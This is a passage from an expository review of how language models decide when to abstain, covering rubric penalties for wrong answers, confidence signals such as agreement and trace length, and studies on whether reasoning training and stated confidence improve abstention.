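The two closed-rubric columns score the same answers at different penalties, so the difference between them is the error rate. With the check, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28 to 9 per 100 questions and its right answers from 71 to 61, so the check removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones. It removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones for GPT-5, 32 and 13 for Grok 4, and 10 and 3 for Claude Opus 4.5.

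With these numbers, the check raises every model's score once the penalty is a little over half a point, even if the question never mentions the penalty. At a penalty of 1, the check helped GPT-5 by 0.23 points per question when the penalty was hidden and by 0.12 when it was stated. For Grok 4, the gains were 0.19 and 0.04. So ordinary benchmarks discourage the check because they don't penalize errors. The experiment gives much less support to the idea that the penalty also has to be stated in the question.

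The visible rubric helps at a penalty of 0, where a system given the scoring rule can switch from abstaining to picking its better answer. But this means the check itself did not produce the improvement at every penalty. At 0, a different procedure replaced it and improved accuracy by only 1 or 2 points.

The experiment has other limits. The check needs two answers and a comparison for every question, and the scoring doesn't count this extra computation. Kalai and colleagues also didn't train any model on open-rubric benchmarks. They showed that the scores would reward a developer for reducing hallucinations, but not that developers would respond or that the resulting models would hallucinate less.

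The most worrying results are at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four models had negative scores without the check. Each would have done better by replying "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. Their negative scores mean that they were right on less than 75% of the questions they answered at a penalty of 3, and less than 90% at a penalty of 9.

### A rematch between two small models

The article also settles which of OpenAI's two small reasoning models has more knowledge, a question OpenAI's earlier comparison left open. The team ran both models on SimpleQA again, first with the questions alone and then with a rubric that gave no credit for abstaining.

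| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Closed rubric: right / wrong / abstained | 16.0% / 20.8% / 63.2% | 20.6% / 76.8% / 2.6% |
| Open rubric, λ = 0: right / wrong / abstained | 21.8% / 76.7% / 1.5% | 20.2% / 79.3% / 0.4% |

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 1.6 points higher than the other model, a small but statistically significant lead. The conventional test had ranked the two models' knowledge in the wrong order because it treated GPT-5-mini's abstentions as a lack of knowledge. This result supports forced answers as well as open rubrics, since a rubric with no penalty is a forced-answer test with an instruction to guess.

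When told to guess, GPT-5-mini gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions, with 5.8 more right and 55.9 more wrong. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the answers it had been withholding were right. Withholding them was the better choice at any penalty above about 0.1 per wrong answer.

### Does the test measure self-knowledge or obedience?

A low open-rubric score is hard to interpret because the model may misjudge how likely it is to be right, or it may judge this correctly but fail to act on the stated penalty. The *Nature* article attributes the negative scores to overconfidence, but failure to act on the penalty could partly explain them.

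Wu and colleagues tried to separate these skills. They tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MedQA (questions from medical licensing exams), MMLU and GPQA. A wrong answer lost 8, 4, 0.25 or 0.125 times the points that a right answer gained. Every question had four options, so at the two lower penalties even a blind guess gains points on average, and a model should always answer.

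At the high penalties, stating the rubric usually helped a little. Wu and colleagues got much larger gains by splitting the task into three separate prompts. They first asked the question without mentioning a penalty, then asked the model how confident it was in its answer, and finally gave it the scoring and asked whether to answer or refuse. The table shows points per question, averaged over the six models.

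| Prompt | MedQA, λ = 8 | MMLU, λ = 8 | GPQA, λ = 8 | GPQA, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty not stated | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 | 0.35 |
| Penalty stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 | 0.34 |
| Three separate prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 | 0.30 |

A gambling task helps explain the gap. The model picks one of four boxes or refuses, with no question to answer, and the scoring is the same as for real questions. In the most extreme version, a right choice earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, so refusing is always best. The models tested refused 93–99% of the time in this version, but only 6–42% of the time on GPQA questions with the same scoring. They could evidently work out when a bet was bad, but often failed to do so while also answering a hard question.

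The models' written reasoning shows the same failure. In one response, with a penalty of 8 and a stated confidence of 95%, the model calculated the expected gain as 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 and decided to answer. In another, with the same confidence and penalty, the model skipped the calculation and concluded that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain. The three-prompt method made explicit calculations far more common, but a single prompt that listed the same three steps brought no consistent improvement.

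Reasoning models also gained little from being told the penalty. On GPQA with a penalty of 8, stating it changed o3-mini's score from −1.69 to −1.74 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.68 to −1.41. Using three separate prompts raised the scores to −0.52 and −0.23, which is still worse than never answering. Those models are now old. GPT-5 and Grok 4 responded more strongly in the *Nature* experiment, which suggests some progress, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Some later experiments also found models that barely react to stated penalties.

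Better wording can fix part of this problem. Wu and colleagues' prompt required the model to work out the break-even confidence, while the *Nature* article's example for a one-point penalty adds "hence abstain if <50% likely to be correct". Even with the threshold given, the model still has to estimate its confidence and follow the instruction.

For someone choosing an assistant, it may not matter which skill failed, because a model that answers despite low internal confidence is no more useful than one that is wrongly confident. A developer trying to fix the model does need to know which skill failed, and can't learn this from an open-rubric score. The developer could extract a confidence score for each of the same questions and check whether answering only above a fixed threshold gives better results than the model's own decisions.

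### Who chooses the penalty?

Any choice of penalties is somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues accept this but say the thresholds could even be random, as long as the question states them. Everyone can then agree on how to grade an answer, even if they disagree about how much a mistake matters in real life. Similarly, students would have no fair complaint about an exam's penalty if it were printed at the top.

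This is a good reply for a single question or a single penalty. It is weaker for a leaderboard that averages over several penalties, because the ranking can depend on whether the scoring penalizes wrong answers or rewards abstaining. The last two models in the earlier table both follow the stated penalty. Averaged over penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, the first scores 55.5 points per 100 questions and the second 48.75. When the same rubrics are written as rewards for abstaining, the averages become 85.5 and 86.25, and the second model ranks higher. Reporting the score at each penalty separately avoids this problem.

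### Behaviour when nobody states a penalty

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that users rarely attach a scoring rule to their questions. The *Nature* article concedes this and says that closed rubrics are closer to real use. A model could learn to abstain when it sees a rubric and keep guessing otherwise. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63% to 1.5% when the instructions changed, so a model's behaviour under one set of instructions can be a very poor guide to its behaviour under another.

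In some settings the operator can state the threshold for the user. The preprint allows for putting it in the system message, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the conversation starts. A hospital could tell a model to answer staff questions only when it is at least 95% sure. An open-rubric test with the same threshold and similar questions would then be quite close to actual use.

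A general-purpose chatbot has no such operator to judge each question, and the right threshold varies a lot. The article contrasts making up an acronym's meaning, which is usually harmless, with making up an elevator's capacity. Kalai and colleagues add that the same question can have different stakes. A wrong birthday is trivial in most conversations but could be serious if a hospital needs the date to verify a patient's treatment. In such cases, a model has to infer the penalty from context.

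Wu and colleagues leave this problem open. Their example is a patient's medical record, where existing illnesses make a wrong decision more dangerous but no one has specified a numerical penalty. The *Nature* article suggests that closed-rubric tests with penalties suited to each context could measure whether a model recognizes how serious an error would be, although it notes that different harms are hard to compare. Such a test would revive the disagreements about penalties that open rubrics were meant to avoid.

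A model can also say "I would guess", leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant, and any of these may be more useful than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") are deliberately simple. A model trained heavily on this kind of scoring might learn to abstain where a hedged answer would have served the user better.

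## Does more reasoning help a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones?

A system can abstain sensibly only if it has a signal that indicates which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning improves such signals, partly because they have measured different signals on different kinds of question.

### Six confidence signals

| Signal | How to compute it | Access needed | Main weakness |
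|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number or a phrase | Text only | Clusters at high values and depends on the prompt |
| Agreement | Sample several answers and measure how often they match | Text only, but several runs | Misses errors the model repeats |
| P(True) | Show the model its answer and read the probability it gives to "True" | Token probabilities | The misconception behind the answer can also affect the verdict |
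| Trace length | Count the tokens of reasoning | The trace or its token count | Means different things for different models and tasks |
| Token confidence in the trace | Summarize the token probabilities along the reasoning | Probabilities of reasoning tokens | Many companies don't release them |
| Probe | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activations | Model weights and labelled answers | Often ranks answers less well on new kinds of question |

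Stated confidence is the easiest kind of confidence to collect, but models often use only a few high values. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training, ten confidence levels to choose from. It chose the level centred on 85% or the one centred on 95% for more than 80% of trivia questions.

For agreement, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, sampled five answers to each prompt and calculated their entropy,

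−Σ p(a) log p(a),

where p(a) is the share of samples that gave answer a. Five matching answers give 0, and a split of four to one gives 0.50. The ROC AUC for spotting errors was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o made few errors on the 130 prompts, so its figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.77. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, found agreement more reliable than the model's own likelihood or its verdict on its answer, above all for ambiguous questions.

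Researchers at Anthropic studied P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). P(True) worked better when the model saw several of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. The researchers also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer, before proposing one. A system could use P(IK) to abstain without generating any reasoning tokens, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated on new tasks.

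*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) treats the model's uncertainty over its reasoning trace as a curve, described by features such as slope. On grade-school mathematics and logic problems, these features predicted whether the final answer was right with a ROC AUC of up to 0.81. Computing these features requires the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, which proprietary services don't expose, so *SELFDOUBT* uses the text of the trace instead. It compares how often the model expresses doubt with how often it checks its work.

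### An error the model makes every time

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives that answer in all ten samples. Taking a hundred samples instead would not expose the error, because agreement measures how consistently the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is correct.

In an invented example with 100 questions, the system releases an answer only if all samples agree. Reasoning fixes most of the errors that vary across samples but few of those that repeat.

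| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong, with scattered answers | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong, with the same answer every time | 20 | 15 |
| Coverage | 80% | 95% |
| Selective risk | 25% | 15.8% |
| ROC AUC of agreement | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Points at λ = 1 | 40 | 65 |

Reasoning makes the system much more useful, but agreement becomes worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, because most of the remaining errors are ones that agreement can't detect. A lower ROC AUC therefore doesn't mean users see more wrong answers.

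*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models get larger, errors that vary across repeated samples become much rarer, while errors that repeat stay about as common or increase. Four types of detector all struggled with the repeated errors. Adding a probe on a second model helped, since different models often repeat different mistakes.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights, prompts and grading the same. Each model answered every problem on five benchmarks eight times, and the study measured how often two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem matched. For the 32-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised the match rate from 30% to 49% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 61% to 74% on GPQA-Diamond. The rate rose in all ten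 model-benchmark pairs, and in nine out of nine when the comparison included only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice.

Agreement also ranked answers slightly less well with reasoning on. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its ROC AUC fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for the smaller model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger one. As in the invented example, this decline came with far fewer errors. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

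Multiple-choice tests limit every signal, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Suppose a model of accuracy a knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses the rest, with probability c of guessing right. Then K = (a − c)/(1 − c), and the highest possible ROC AUC is

K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a).

Althoubi applies this formula to Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond. With 38.6% accuracy and four options, the ceiling is 0.735, so the observed 0.605 is less bad than it looks. The ceiling is only approximate, because the formula assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, which Lord called implausible for people taking exams.

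### Reasoning models state their confidence better

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from Yoon and colleagues. They compared six reasoning models with versions that had no reasoning training or had reasoning turned off, on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on expected calibration error, Brier score and ROC AUC. The table shows three pairs on two sets of factual questions.

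| Without → with reasoning training | TriviaQA: calibration error | TriviaQA: ROC AUC | NonambigQA: calibration error | NonambigQA: ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

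Better accuracy doesn't explain these gains. GLM-Z1 answered fewer NonambigQA questions correctly than GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but its confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right. For the other two model pairs, ROC AUC rose by only 0.01 to 0.03. So small a rise would do little for a tester who fits a threshold to labelled answers, though the better calibration would help a user who takes "90% sure" literally.

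In the three exceptions, the model without reasoning training had the higher ROC AUC and behaved much like the hypothetical Model N described earlier. These models tended to state 95% confidence when their answer appeared among the options and 85% when they had to choose the closest option. Both figures were overconfident, but the difference between them was enough to rank the answers fairly well.

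To find out when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues stopped the reasoning at every tenth of its length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. For the reasoning models, both calibration and ranking generally improved as the trace went on. R1-Distill's ROC AUC on TriviaQA rose from 0.689 with no reasoning to 0.782 with the full trace. Most of this gain only brings it up to the 0.769 that Qwen2.5-Instruct scored without reasoning training. Stopping a model before it has reasoned may simply put it at a disadvantage.

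Removing the passages in R1-Distill's reasoning traces where it backtracked or explored alternatives lowered ROC AUC to 0.734 and nearly quadrupled the calibration error. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made the model overconfident but raised ROC AUC to 0.837. Hedging therefore seems to help with calibration, while considering alternatives seems to help with both calibration and ranking. Three worked examples of this style of reasoning also improved models that had not been trained in it. Adding "Wait" to make a reasoning model continue did not reliably help.

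The study's main tables give Qwen3-32B's thinking mode exactly the same figures as QwQ, a different model, in every column. One row is probably a copy of the other, which makes up to six of the 36 comparisons doubtful. Qwen3-32B should provide the cleanest comparison because it can run with or without reasoning, but its reported rise in ROC AUC on TriviaQA, from 0.650 to 0.807 with reasoning, may be unreliable. The other pairs still support the main result.

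### What a long trace means

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested whether shorter reasoning is associated with right answers, using six reasoning models and ten datasets. Trace length separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as stated confidence did, with an ROC AUC within two or three points (out of 100) on average. In the models without reasoning training, length carried little information about whether an answer was right.

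Devic and colleagues also combined the two signals by rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then adding them. For the four larger models, the sum ranked answers better than either signal alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The method needs no labelled answers, but it needs a batch of earlier responses to set the scale.

Among questions of similar difficulty, trace length still gave some indication of whether an answer was right, so difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain why longer traces end in more wrong answers. A better explanation may be that longer traces contain more points where the model could have continued in several ways. The tokens at these points include "maybe" and "perhaps", and counting how often the 50 most uncertain tokens appeared worked about as well as measuring length.

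Devic and colleagues concluded that reasoning training makes length a signal of correctness. Althoubi's results contradict this as a general rule. On MATH-500, length had an average ROC AUC of 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for other models, and the best result came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training. Althoubi's explanation is that solutions to open-ended mathematics problems vary greatly in length for any model, whereas answers to multiple-choice questions vary little unless the model reasons at length. Both findings can be true if reasoning training makes length informative on some tests but isn't necessary on others.

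In ordinary samples, the length of a reasoning trace is linked to accuracy mostly because harder attempts run longer, so shortening a trace doesn't remove the difficulty. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared traces that followed the same plan at different lengths, and the link almost disappeared.

How well length predicts errors also varies a lot between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's MATH-500 responses into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93% right in its best group and 44% in its longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84% right in its longest group, only a few points below its best. A rule that rejects the longest tenth of traces would catch many errors from DeepSeek-R1, but with Qwen3 it would mostly discard right answers. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one,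 depending on the benchmark. The lengths of right and wrong traces still overlapped so much that length alone is a weak basis for judging a single answer.

### Search agents and a cheaper form of agreement

A model's stated confidence can still help tell its right answers from its wrong ones after a long series of searches. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave two models questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. Accuracy was close to zero when the score was below 70, and more than double the overall average when it was above 95. The overall average was about 30% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

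The models' confidence scores ranked their answers usefully but were far too high. Even the better model got only 53% right when it stated 90–94% confidence. If a correct answer earns one point, 90% confidence would justify answering at a penalty of up to 9 points per mistake, but 53% accuracy justifies it only if the penalty is below about 1.1. The prompt also told the models never to reply that they couldn't find the answer, so only the confidence scores indicated which answers were more likely to be wrong.

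Ou and colleagues used confidence scores to decide when an agent should try a question again. With up to ten attempts per question, gpt-oss-120b reached 52.1% accuracy using 3.8 attempts on average, compared with 47.5% when taking the most common of ten answers. This shows that confidence can be useful after long reasoning, but the study didn't compare agents with and without reasoning, so we can't tell whether reasoning made it useful.

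Measuring agreement takes several runs per question, which *CaTS*, a 2026 conference paper, tries to avoid. During training, the method samples many answers, calculates how well they agree and teaches the model to predict that figure. The model can then produce a confidence score in a single pass, and, according to the 2025 preprint, the method needs no labelled answers. In one experiment, the system drew up to 16 samples and stopped early if one scored highly enough, which raised accuracy on MathQA from 73.7% to 83.6%. This gain comes from better sampling and doesn't measure abstention. Since the model learns to predict agreement, it would probably learn to be confident about the errors it always repeats.

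### Fewer abstentions after reasoning training

The main evidence on the other side comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones. The datasets cover six situations in which a model should not give a definite answer:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
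- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the context leaves out a necessary fact
- the user's intention is unclear

In one example, the model is asked how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but isn't told the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the team took ordinary benchmark questions and deleted everything before the final question. Saying "I don't know", pointing out the missing fact, or giving a partial answer with caveats all counted as abstaining.

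Two comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning training. One is between DeepSeek's distilled R1 model and Llama 3.3 70B, from which DeepSeek made it, and the other is between s1.1 and Qwen2.5 32B. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Recall fell by 24% on average after reasoning training, and it also fell on mathematics and science, the subjects the training had targeted. When a question lacked a fact needed to answer it, the models often invented one and then solved the resulting problem.

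A larger token budget didn't fix this. When s1.1's budget rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its recall stayed flat on one set of altered mathematics problems and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

A small Llama model judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences on single datasets mean little. The drop appeared in both pairs, though. A separate experiment used the Tülu 3 series, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, and abstention also got worse there after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that such rewards teach a model to give a definite answer, and questions without one are rare in its training.

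### Overconfidence after long reasoning

Several studies find that more reasoning also makes models overconfident on answerable questions. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) compared models with expert confidence levels on human and planetary health and found that larger thinking budgets made the models overconfident. The best reasoning model was right 48.7% of the time, while a system with web search reached 89.3%. If a model lacks a fact, looking it up is likely to help more than thinking longer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gpt-oss-20b abstained on a question at low reasoning effort, but with more reasoning it went from doubt to a confident wrong answer.

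*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Between low and high effort, calibration error on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Because accuracy on these questions is always zero, calibration error is just the model's average confidence. Higher confidence in wrong answers misleads anyone who takes the numbers literally. But it makes confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones only if confidence in right answers grows by less, which can't be measured on questions the model always gets wrong. In the AIME experiments by Jurayj and colleagues, confidence in right answers also rose with the reasoning budget.

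Reasoning can also change how a signal relates to correctness. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals. For the smaller Qwen3 model, a higher probability for the final answer counted in favour of that answer being right with reasoning off, but against it with reasoning on. This fits the earlier concern that such a probability mostly measures how firmly the trace has already settled the answer. However, the weight in the formula shows only what the probability adds once the other five signals are known, so the probability could still rank answers correctly when used alone.

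The wording of a reasoning trace may affect a model's confidence more than the trace's length does. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) added or suppressed confidence-related phrases in traces and found that these phrases affected the model's confidence, while changes in length had no consistent effect. A model that writes "definitely" several times may become more confident without finding any new evidence.

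### Do the findings conflict?

The findings of Yoon and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues mostly don't conflict, because the two studies asked different kinds of question. Trivia questions have answers, so a better-informed model should abstain on fewer of them. The question about the dog's dose has no definite answer without the dog's weight, however much the model knows, so the right response is to ask for it. Of the six situations in AbstentionBench, only outdated information clearly involves answers that exist but that the model lacks.

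The studies also measured different abilities. ROC AUC depends only on how the model ranks its answers by confidence, while recall also depends on the model's threshold for abstaining. Suppose a model has a hidden confidence for each of eight questions and abstains when that confidence is below 0.5.

| | Four unanswerable questions | Four answerable questions | Recall | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
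| Before reasoning training | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 75% | 0.875 |
| After reasoning training | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 | 0% | 1 |

In this invented example, the ranking becomes perfect, but the model stops abstaining. A tester who could see the scores would set the threshold at 0.85 and catch every unanswerable question, but a user who sees only the replies would find the second model worse.

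There is some evidence that models detect some questions they should abstain on but answer them anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning traces than in the final answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision, so the models could identify at least some of these questions when instructed to. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but that the models often fail to abstain when it isn't. Doubts in the trace are still an imperfect substitute for a good confidence score. Counting them as abstentions lowered precision, particularly for s1.1, which its developers designed to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. Yoon and colleagues used no unanswerable questions, and Kirichenko and colleagues collected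 no confidence scores, so neither study shows whether reasoning improves the ranking of answers by confidence when questions have missing information.

Results still conflict somewhat, even for questions with known answers. Reasoning at its natural length seems to improve stated confidence, but forcing a model to reason longer or giving it a larger reasoning budget often doesn't, and sometimes makes it overconfident. Reasoning also appears to help stated confidence more than agreement, which ranked answers slightly worse in Althoubi's tests. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models released in 2025 or earlier, so the size of these effects in the best current models is uncertain. A model that reasons better may not have a better confidence signal, so developers need to test the signal they plan to use.

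### Checking the pieces of an answer

If models overlook missing information, one remedy is to make them list what an answer depends on. Şenol (2026) does this in *When Should LLMs Abstain?* with Chain-of-Self-Questioning. The model lists the information it needs, then scores its confidence in each piece from 0 to 1. If the average is at least 0.9, it answers using the pieces it accepted. Otherwise, it abstains. This takes three model calls instead of one.

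Şenol compared the method with ordinary step-by-step prompting, in which the model had to answer every question. Şenol tested eleven models on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, and five on a set of short factual questions from Natural Questions. The last two rows are calculated from Şenol's averages.

| | TruthfulQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 87.6% | 83.0% |
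| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 13.1 → 8.9 | 41.2 → 27.4 |
| Right answers per 100 questions | 86.9 → 78.7 | 58.8 → 55.6 |
| Penalty above which the method helps | about 2 | about 0.23 |

On TruthfulQA, ordinary prompting had correctly answered 69% of the questions the method abstained on, so the method lost about two right answers for each wrong one it avoided. This was still better than abstaining at random, where 87% of the withheld answers would have been right. On Natural Questions, where the models made more errors, the method avoided more than four wrong answers for each right one it lost.

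Eight of the eleven models, including both GPT-5.5 and the small Mistral 7B, scored between 88% and 90% on TruthfulQA with ordinary prompting, so the test may not measure factual knowledge very well. Şenol also didn't compare the method with asking for a single confidence score, so the results don't show that any improvement comes from splitting the question up.

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, use outside evidence instead of the model's own confidence. Their system splits a scientific claim or question into conditions and marks some as critical. A separate language model compares each condition with sentences from the evidence and estimates the probability that they support or contradict it. The system abstains when the resulting confidence score falls below a threshold. Across six models, this substantially reduced errors at moderate coverage, while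 accuracy without abstention differed only modestly between models. Because the checker is separate, it may catch a mistake that the answering model would repeat every time.

The combined score can still be high when one piece lacks support. Abdaljalil and colleagues use the largest difference between support and contradiction among the critical conditions as the confidence score. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, one well-supported condition can therefore produce a confident "yes" even if the evidence doesn't address another. Şenol averages the scores, so nine pieces scored 1 and one scored 0 still give 0.9. One of Şenol's variants also requires every critical piece to score at least 0.4. A stricter minimum would catch more unsupported pieces but quickly lower coverage. If an answer depends on ten pieces and each independently has a 95% chance of passing, the system would answer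 only about 60% of the time.

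## Should the model or a separate filter decide when to abstain?

A confidence score reduces errors only if it affects which answers reach the user. The model can use its own confidence to decide when to write "I don't know", or a separate filter can withhold answers with low confidence scores. If models already use their confidence well, a filter adds little and a benchmark can test the model alone. Otherwise, testing the model alone will understate how useful it would be with a filter, which takes only a few lines of code to add.

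### Ten models that kept answering

Wang and colleagues built RiskEval to test whether models act on the confidence they state. They gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3 Flash, and two reason at length. The researchers told the models the scoring, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and asked for an answer and a numerical confidence, but didn't give them the break-even confidence τ.

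Two measures compare the model's decision with a simple rule, which is to answer if the stated confidence c is at least τ.

- Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model does what the rule recommends.
- Normalized regret is |c − τ| when the model and the rule disagree, and 0 when they agree. A model that is 60% sure and answers at a penalty of 9, where τ is 0.9, has a regret of 0.3 on that question.

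The models' abstention rate stayed almost the same as the penalty for a wrong answer rose to 100. Their stated confidence didn't change much either, so they weren't becoming more cautious in their estimates. Policy consistency was high at penalties up to 5, where answering is often what the rule requires, and fell sharply at 10 and above.

The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam for five of the models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The last column shows what the same answers would have scored if a program had applied the rule to the model's stated confidence. Scores are in threshold form, which is points divided by 1 + λ.

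| | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score when the model decides | Score when the rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.761 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 0.935 | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Always abstain | – | – | 0 | 0 |

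The rule helped every model, and it helped GPT-5-nano enormously. It probably withheld nearly all of GPT-5-nano's answers, because τ is at least 0.909 at these penalties and the model's average confidence was 0.506. Constant abstention would have scored slightly better, and none of the ten models beat it on this test even with the rule. On GPQA Diamond, three models did, by at most 0.007 points.

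The rule can also make a model's score worse. GPT-5-nano got most GSM8K problems right, but its stated confidence averaged only about 0.81, so at high penalties the rule lowered its score from 0.005 to 0.002.

Policy consistency and regret don't measure reliability. A model that reported 100% confidence every time and answered every question would have perfect consistency and no regret, however often it was wrong. Qwen3-Next-Thinking had the lowest regret of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, yet five of the others scored better.

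These results support testing both the model and the system. The model's own score shows what someone using a plain chat window can expect. A company that can add the rule needs the system's score and its coverage, because a score near 0 may just mean that the system hardly ever answers.

### Confidence does affect abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to four-option multiple choice and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model in up to four phases.

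1. The model has to choose an option. The researchers record the probability it gives to that option, adjusted for overconfidence, and separately ask how confident it is.
2. The model sees the same questions with a fifth option, which is to abstain.
3. The researchers alter the model's internal activations to raise or lower its confidence, and check whether it abstains less or more.
4. The prompt tells the model to abstain if its confidence is below a given threshold, which varies from 0 to 100%.

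In the second phase, GPT-4o's confidence from the first phase predicted its abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, which is the break-even point for a penalty of about 3.3, although there was no penalty in the prompt. The prompt did contain a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer, followed by "It's better to be safe than sorry". Different wording could well have produced a different threshold.

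In the third phase, the researchers tested whether confidence causally affects abstention, using only Gemma. They averaged the model's activations on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28% of questions without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence. A statistical analysis attributed about two-thirds of the effect to changes in confidence and a quarter to changes in how the model used it. However, the researchers defined "high confidence" as a large gap between the model's best answer and the abstain option, so their intervention may have contained a direct preference for answering as well as confidence.

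In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but it didn't apply the threshold literally. The fitted model implies that it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

stated threshold ≈ 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch where the two are equal. At 80% confidence GPT-4o switched at a stated threshold of about 46%. With a stated threshold of 90%, the formula has it abstaining more often than not even at 100% confidence.

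### Using confidence badly

Even when a model's confidence causes it to abstain, it may choose poorly which questions to skip. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the other 56.6%. Abstaining removed about 23 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 34 right ones. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, that is worthwhile only when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.5 points. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only 5 percentage points, to 69.1%.

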